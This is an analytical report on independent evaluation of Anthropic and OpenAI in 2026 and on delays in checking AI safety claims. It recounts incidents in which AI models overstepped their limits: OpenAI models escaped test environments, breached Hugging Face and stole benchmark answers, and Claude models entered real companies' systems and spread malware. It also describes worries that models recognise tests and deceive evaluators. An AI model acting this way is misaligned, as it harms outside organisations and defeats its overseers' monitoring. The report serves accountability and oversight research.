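The November review came closest to contradicting Anthropic, which had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in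 place before it reaches that point.

Anthropic had trained more powerful models by the time METR published its doubts. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic completed one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If a clear breach of the threshold in July had gone unreported until November, Anthropic could have trained at least one more model without the stronger protections.

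METR could also report on newer models because it had spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. On the same day as the review, it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes the company as it was only weeks earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

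The public could not check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. This independent check was far more recent than the review of July's models, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can start before a model is finished. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees.

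Apollo Research has argued for starting outside testing early. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, which supports his point about timing regardless of the agents' aims.

Apollo Research also doubts that tests of the finished model are reliable enough, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it will in use. Testers who see only the finished model's answers could then pass a model that is deceiving them. Someone who can examine the training may find out whether it rewarded the model for deception.

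Developers could do this testing themselves, and Apollo Research concedes that they know their own training far better than an outsider could. But it argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting deception and use what they learn at several companies. An outsider can also inspect trade secrets and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible. Apollo would benefit from more of this work, but its argument also depends on other companies taking part, since an evaluator with only one client can't apply lessons from one company to another.

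On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic withheld.

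These terms are better for evaluators than the ones companies had wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since evaluators are targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

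Some of Anthropic's outside evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest have a narrow task and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

METR accepts no money from developers for this work, though it accepts free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which would give Accenture a reason not to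 upset its client.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own first agreements on 16 November 2026, with four organisations. It calls them embedded assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
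| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring again | Narrower than METR had proposed; the second task is only a preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

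Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI has selected. METR's access includes intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses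 to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

Apollo therefore has more freedom on redactions than METR and Redwood had in the summer, when they could not even mention that OpenAI had removed something. But its reports may not be prompt. If Apollo had begun on the day of the announcement, its four months would have ended in mid-March 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 98 days after GPT-5, so it could easily release another model before then. The assessors will also examine training and monitoring practices, which can outlast a model, but OpenAI does not have to wait for the results before a launch.

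### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, after Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of his pledge.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow tasks, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This could discourage the employees with the most to report.

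Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He knows the arrangements well, but he also has a grievance against OpenAI. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and gives each organisation different terms. Its publisher also has a grievance and is suing OpenAI over copyright.

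OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking its safety claims. It says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. It also expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

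Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and he thinks the organisations are credible, but he does not think the agreements meet Altman's pledge. He is troubled that OpenAI cited the accord and left out the pledge, which was much stronger. He also has doubts about Goodfire's role, which he thinks looks like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

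The critics are right about the wording, because someone who can speak only to approved colleagues and cannot read the company's messages is hardly working as an employee. Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could offer much more, although it too withheld some information. OpenAI's best defence is that this is only a first phase, and the access it grants in the next one will show whether Altman's pledge still stands.

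## How old the models are in published academic studies

Academics usually publish their tests of a model after its developer has released a newer one. Three audits from 2026 measured this lag. In medicine, the average lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. Most of the audited studies measure how well AI performs a task, and few test a developer's safety claims, so the figures are only an indirect guide to how long academics take to check such claims.

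### What the audits measured

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work on language models published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found 11,628 papers. They searched the titles and abstracts for the names of model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and could calculate a lag for 5,775 papers, about half.

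A model's age is a crude measure of how outdated a study is, because a cheap model can be weak on the day it comes out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore measured capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They started with 112,303 papers from 2022 to early 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. An AI model sorted the papers and extracted the details, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand. They could calculate a capability gap for 12,668 papers.

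Iacono worked on a much smaller scale. He picked 40 studies that appeared in the year to 17 July 2026, aiming for variety in subject and type of publication, and published his notes on each.

| Audit | Definition of lag | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Quarters from the latest release in the newest model family a paper names to the paper's publication | Mean rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026 |
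| Gringras and Salahshoor | Index points between the best model a paper tested and the best one publicly available at the time of testing | Median of 10.45 points, growing by 4.07 a year |
| Iacono | Days from the release of the newest model tested to the study's appearance | Median of 281 days; 35 of 40 studies included a model family that already had a successor |

The gap of 10.45 points equals about ten months of progress, since the best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period. But the estimate depends on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18 per cent of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a date. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year.

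In the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. These are the only papers that required no guess about dates, but they may not be typical, because researchers who report their dates may be unusually careful. The median gap was above zero under every assumption, so the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best available, though the gap was probably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

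Iacono's results describe only the 40 studies he chose, whose newest models were between 11 and 939 days old. The median age was 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, and 395 days (about 13 months) for the 25 journal articles, roughly the age at which Anthropic now retires its models. Most of these studies will have used older evidence than the figures suggest, because he counted only the newest model in each one.

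### Why the lag grows by itself

If researchers keep testing the same models, a field's average lag grows even if no one is working more slowly. For example, if every paper tests a model family whose developer has stopped releasing new versions, papers published this quarter will be one quarter further behind than those published last quarter.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues corrected for this by calculating what the lag would have been if medical researchers had kept using the mix of model families found in 2023 papers. In this scenario, families still getting new releases stayed fairly current, while the others aged a full quarter every quarter. The average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026.

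The lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, compared with the 0.753 it would have grown if medical researchers had not moved to newer models. Their updates therefore prevented 56 per cent of the growth (95 per cent confidence interval 50 to 65 per cent), so they were updating at little more than half the rate needed to keep the lag constant.

If researchers had kept testing the same models, the capability gap between those models and the best ones would have grown by about 12.5 points a year, as fast as the best models improved. It grew by about a third of that, so by this rough estimate the tested models improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones. The two audits used different measures and mostly different papers, so neither confirms the other's numbers, but both found that researchers were moving to newer models too slowly to keep up.

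One old model accounts for much of the lag. In the medical audit, the median lag was eight quarters for the 2,070 papers that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, and one quarter for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o-series. But the name ChatGPT has covered many models, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues appear to have treated ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 as one discontinued family. If so, a paper whose abstract mentioned only "ChatGPT" would count as years out of date even if the researchers had used GPT-4o.

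Gringras and Salahshoor faced the same problem and assumed that an unspecified "ChatGPT" meant a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023. When they instead guessed the model from the date, their median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points. The ambiguity matters less to their result than the missing test dates do. The medical audit did not run a similar check.

### Whether careful studies have to be late

Randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to treatments by chance, provided the strongest medical evidence but used the oldest models. The median trial involved a model family whose latest release was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Only 84 of the 11,628 papers were randomised trials, and 58 of those named a model family in the title or abstract.

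Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the trials had tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. They concluded that trials are out of date mainly because of the models researchers choose, and that researchers could choose differently. Trials take one to two years from design to publication, while model families are superseded every six to nine months. But among papers on families that were still getting new releases, trials lagged no further behind than other studies.

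The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials tested a family that was still active, which is too few to detect a modest delay. Lag is also measured from the family's latest release, whichever version the researchers used, so it hides delay within an active family. Two papers on GPT-4 published in the same quarter would have the same lag even if one team had finished its experiments two years before the other. And a slow trial may begin with a current model that the developer discontinues before the results come out, in which case the audit would count it as a trial of a discontinued family.

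The capability audit is better evidence that researchers' choice of model matters, because it compares models at the time of testing and so excludes the time spent on peer review. Even where researchers gave the date, the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best available. About 4,000 papers tested a model when its developer already offered a more capable one in the same family, released within 90 days of it. Many researchers presumably chose the cheaper or more familiar model, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not investigate the reasons.

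Careful studies need not lag as far behind new models as most do. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers specify the newest available model when they register a trial and adapt as new ones appear, or design the trial so that they can swap the model. But changing models midway divides the participants between models, so the researchers must either recruit more people or accept less certain results.

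Some journal authors add new models shortly before publication. In Iacono's collection, an article on whether ChatGPT follows guidelines for treating prolonged seizures began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and added GPT-5 in August 2025. It was published that month, when GPT-5 was about 21 days old. Posting a preprint quickly does not make up for choosing an old model. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

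Researchers can shorten the delay with better choices, but they cannot remove it. If they run a year-long trial, they will usually report the results after the developer has released a successor, even if they start on the day the model comes out. They have a better chance of reporting before the developer retires the model they tested.

### The Oxford health-advice study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Oxford, became the best-known example of this problem in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from home care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and told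 the rest to use whatever they normally would, which was usually an internet search.

When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

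Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, objected that the study had covered only three models. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, OpenAI had by then upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. Axios made a similar complaint about AI therapy research that used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku and was led by someone at Brown University.

The dates support Roose. The researchers collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months after they finished. GPT-4o was about 100 days old when the first participants used it and about 21 months old on publication. Most of the lag came after the experiment, so choosing a newer model at the start would hardly have helped.

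His objection applies most strongly to how people described the results. The headlines included the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. The two news articles named the models further down, but someone who read only the headlines would have assumed they applied to the chatbots then on sale. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of academic abstracts also draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and they found that the practice was growing.

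Iacono argues that a dated result is still evidence about the system that researchers tested, though it may support narrower conclusions as time passes. Bean and colleagues wrote that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care, and the release of GPT-5.2 does not change that finding about those models.

Some of the findings may apply to newer models. Participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often did not include it in their answers. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory conducted the study, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. A newer model that only knows more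 medicine would not solve that problem.

A newer model might instead ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. Their own data give reason for doubt. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on relevant exam questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. Roose's objection is a good reason to repeat the trial with a newer model such as GPT-5.2, but it is not evidence that the fault has gone. Such follow-ups are rare, and only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

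Critics of AI do not seem especially prone to using old models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers that reached negative conclusions about AI with papers that reached positive ones and found no significant difference in how far the models trailed the frontier. The comparison partly tests whether critics pick weak models to get bad results.

### How far this applies to safety claims

None of the three audits measured the lag for studies that test developers' safety claims. Gringras and Salahshoor contrast their work with an earlier audit by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which compared safety claims with the evidence behind them but did not focus on the models' age. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked at medical papers that mention safety guardrails but gave no separate lag for them. Only 0.71 per cent of these papers used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, compared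 with 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

Researchers who test a safety claim probably have less freedom to use an old model. A doctor studying whether AI can summarise patients' notes may use whichever chatbot the hospital already has, but someone checking Anthropic's claims about Opus 5 has to test Opus 5. If the choice of model explains much of the lag in medicine, tests of safety claims should avoid that part of it. Designing the study, running it and getting it through peer review would still take time.

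How long a study takes depends on the claim it tests. A researcher can test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests by sending it some, and can post the results as a preprint. Iacono's collection includes a preprint that tested Claude Fable 5 on biomedical problems and recorded its refusals. It appeared about 33 days after the model's launch and 51 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.1. But a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, or gives people sound medical advice, is partly about what people do with it. Testing that may require a trial like Oxford's, and such a trial is likely to come out after a newer model has replaced the one it tested.

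A late study can still prove a safety claim false if it identifies the model it tested. If OpenAI had claimed in 2024 that GPT-4o handled medical questions in a certain way, a 2026 paper could contradict that claim even if newer models had come out since, but only if the paper specified GPT-4o rather than just "ChatGPT".

It is unclear how often researchers fail to identify the model they tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials specified the version, and concluded that the rest could not be attributed to a particular one. But they searched only titles and abstracts, and researchers usually give the version in the methods section. An audit by Ko and colleagues, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 96.9 per cent of 159 papers in leading medical journals gave the version. A version name may still cover several dated releases, and only seven of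 Iacono's 40 studies identified the exact release.

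## AI safety claims that were contradicted, and how long it took

On 16 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and rated its alignment risk as "very low". On 30 July, 105 days later, it disclosed that Opus 4.7 had broken into a real organisation's computer systems during a test. By then it had released two newer Opus models.

That is the longest of the five lags in the table below, which covers only safety claims that can be quoted. The shortest greenwashing lag was four years and five months, about fifteen times as long. But in all five AI cases the developers themselves published the contrary evidence, so the lags mostly measure how quickly companies found and reported their own failures.

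| Claim | Made | Contrary evidence | Made public | Revealed by | Lag | Was the model still the newest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Opus 4.7: risk "very low" | 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 broke into an organisation's systems and reached its data | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 105 days | No, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had followed |
| Anthropic on Opus 4.8: risk "very low" | 28 May 2026 | Three incidents involving other Claude models | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 63 days | No, Opus 5 had followed |
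| Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: risk "very low" | 9 June 2026 | Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 51 days | Newest in their own lines, but Opus 5 was newer |
| Anthropic on Opus 5: risk "very low" | 24 July 2026 | Three incidents involving other Claude models | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 6 days | Yes |
| OpenAI on its tests: a "highly isolated environment" | 21 July 2026 | Models had broken out of test environments before, and OpenAI had missed the signs | 26 August 2026 | OpenAI | 36 days | Yes, for GPT-5.6 Sol |

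Four of the five cases concern the same rating, which Anthropic repeated from card to card, so they are not independent. In the Opus 4.8 card, which thezvi quotes, the company wrote that its overall assessment "remains unchanged" from the Opus 4.7 card. One disclosure then weakened all four statements, including those about models that had not broken into anything.

The disclosure did not prove the rating false either, because Anthropic was rating the risk of very serious harm and the break-ins fell far short of that. The break-ins did make the rating harder to defend, and Anthropic raised it to "low" on 14 August, 120 days after the Opus 4.7 card. Nobody has published proof that the rating was false, so its exposure lag has no firm end date.

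### Pledges that companies dropped or are accused of breaking

Broken pledges need separate treatment because a company can keep a promise for years before breaking it, whereas a safety assurance may be wrong from the start. The best-known broken pledges are also hard to date.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so openly, so there was deception to expose only if it had privately given up on the promise earlier. Within months it had reasons to pause, and it stopped some work, including all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted training. In October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus for selling shares to the public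 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

People who had trusted the old pledge therefore got part of what it promised, but only because Anthropic chose to stop. The company's newer position is more conditional. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. He adds that its business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An outsider would struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down with everyone else, since it could point to any rival that had not slowed.

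The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it broke a pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its computing power between teams, so proof would probably have to come from internal records or staff, as it did with tobacco. The dispute over whether OpenAI has honoured its promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators is easier to follow, because the company published the agreed terms.

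### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could attack computers, with the usual safeguards reduced, and the models had stolen the test answers from Hugging Face's database.

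OpenAI wrote in the same statement that its benchmarks ran "in a highly isolated environment". The statement also explained that the models had reached the internet, so readers could see that the isolation had failed, but not that it had failed before. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report's finding that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face.

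The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the technical report. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In July it had described the attack as a sign of what advanced models could do, and stressed the need for better containment, monitoring and alignment. The August account put more of the blame on OpenAI's earlier inaction.

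The outside investigation could not fully test that account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covered the week of the attack but not the warnings from May and June, so the public depends on OpenAI for information about those warnings.

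OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. It says that its security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. It reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so discovered that its own models had carried out the attack. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, OpenAI might still have found the activity, but it would have had more freedom over when and how much to disclose.

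OpenAI's admission concerned a product that was still current. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 12 days earlier, and did not release GPT-6 Astra until 3 September. But customers could not have inferred much from the admission about the model they were using. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to sell, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. Anyone outside the company who wanted to repeat the test would have needed a model that had never been on sale.

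Another OpenAI assurance shows how careful wording can protect a claim. On 28 July the company wrote that, based on its review so far, it had "not identified any other activity" as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. It admitted that its models had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. About two months later, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* mentioned a report that an OpenAI model had breached the database of Australia's health system. The table omits this case because the breach would contradict OpenAI's statement only if it was comparable in scale and OpenAI already knew of it on 28 July.

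### How long Anthropic took to find the Opus 4.7 break-in

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's account of its findings, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days after Opus 4.7's release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 and rates the risk "very low" | 0 |
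| 28 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models attacked Hugging Face | 96 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cybersecurity tests | 98 |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents and releases Opus 5 | 99 |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations | 102 |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public | 105 |
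| 14 August | Anthropic raises its risk rating to "low" | 120 |
| 16 April 2027 | Earliest date on which Anthropic may retire Opus 4.7 | 365 |

The incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it available. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target. Over four runs, it took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said this incident had the most serious impact of the three. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

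Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in two days of searching. It told the public six days later, three days after notifying the victims. About 98 of the 105 days had passed before anyone at Anthropic began searching, and finding the problem, warning people and preparing the announcement took only seven. By contrast, outside testers have often needed weeks just to get access and analyse results. Anthropic already had the evidence in its own records or its partner's, and it concedes that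 watching the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

The evidence may have existed before Opus 4.7 went on sale, because Anthropic uses such tests to decide how to release a model safely and dates the earliest incidents to April, though it doesn't say which model they involved. If the Opus 4.7 runs took place in the first half of April, Anthropic already had records that counted against the "very low" rating when it published the rating. If they took place later, the rating was reasonable at the time, judging by these incidents alone.

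The timing is more awkward for the Opus 5 card, which Anthropic published on 24 July. Anthropic had found suspicious test records on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the end of the next day. In the card, it recalled its assessment that Fable 5 posed very low risk, and it found nothing newly worrying about how Opus 5 behaved. Some of its staff knew of the incidents on the day it published the card, if not before. The people who wrote or approved the card may not have known, and a card of that length would have been largely finished days earlier. But customers who read it on release day were relying on an assessment that Anthropic already had a reason to reopen.

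Opus 4.7 was superseded but not retired when the news came out, so people were still using it. Anthropic has promised to keep it available until at least 16 April 2027, more than eight months after the disclosure. Anthropic had run the tests without the filters and monitoring that it applies to the version on sale, and says those would have blocked the behaviour. A researcher who bought access to Opus 4.7 could test whether the filters block it, but could not repeat the original test without Anthropic's help.

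Anthropic also used its newer models to reassure people. It said that the oldest of the three models had carried on while the newest had stopped, a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison. Another reason for doubt is that the model that stopped was an internal one that nobody could buy. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks before the disclosure, noticed signs that it was on the real internet but dismissed them. Opus 5 was not involved in any of the incidents, so its customers learned little about how it would have behaved.

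Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to all the records of the incidents. About a month later, it was still planning the review with METR. Until an outside review is complete, the public account of what Opus 4.7 did is Anthropic's own, although Irregular collaborated on it and the affected organisations could presumably dispute it.

### What the companies did next

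OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after the attack, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said it had developed the model with stronger safeguards and that Astra had taken no part in the attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* also quotes the company calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and saying its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

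Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

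The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company gave up a product launch over the kind of fault that had led to the July attack. It does not contradict the September claims, because they were about GPT-6 Astra and the fault was in its intended successor. But it is a reason to check them, because GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to the model that OpenAI had just called the most aligned in the world, and the company has not published evidence that would let outsiders tell whether the weakness was new.

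The tracking site endoflife.date lists GPT-6.2 Astra as released on 17 November and has no entry for GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with better slides, spreadsheets and code, and with lower prices. On one test of professional work, OpenAI says, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's newest Astra model for 75 days, so a researcher who started testing its safety claims on release day had that long to publish before OpenAI replaced it.

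Official pressure on OpenAI came mainly through the courts. The eight attorneys general cited the attack on Hugging Face in their October suits, about three months after it happened. Through a suit, a state can demand the internal records from May and June that the outside investigators did not cover. Anthropic told investors about the risk in its prospectus, which gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can happen when AI acts on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

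### Revenue before and after the disclosures

Both companies sold far more in the third quarter of 2026, which included both disclosures, than in the second.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue | About $11.5 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth between the quarters | 47 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| Operating result, second quarter | Profit of $974 million | Adjusted loss of $10.1 billion |
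| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $567 million | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and OpenAI's come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The second-quarter revenues are calculated from the growth rates.

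Nobody knows how much the companies would have sold without the incidents, so the increase does not establish that customers were undeterred by them. If the disclosure had cost Anthropic a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, that revenue would otherwise have been about $18.8 billion, up 63 per cent, instead of the reported $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent. An outsider could not have spotted the loss from the accounts.

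A critic could use the same accounts to argue the opposite. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140 per cent in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion in the first, but by only 47 per cent in the quarter when it disclosed the break-ins. However, thezvi attributes the slowdown to models that people disliked, including Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, strong competition from Astra, problems with how Fable retains data and perhaps a summer lull. Anthropic also moved from profit to loss, but in *Anthropic-IPO*, the German financial site finanzen.net reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power, which it had to buy at short notice and at much higher prices than under long-term contracts.

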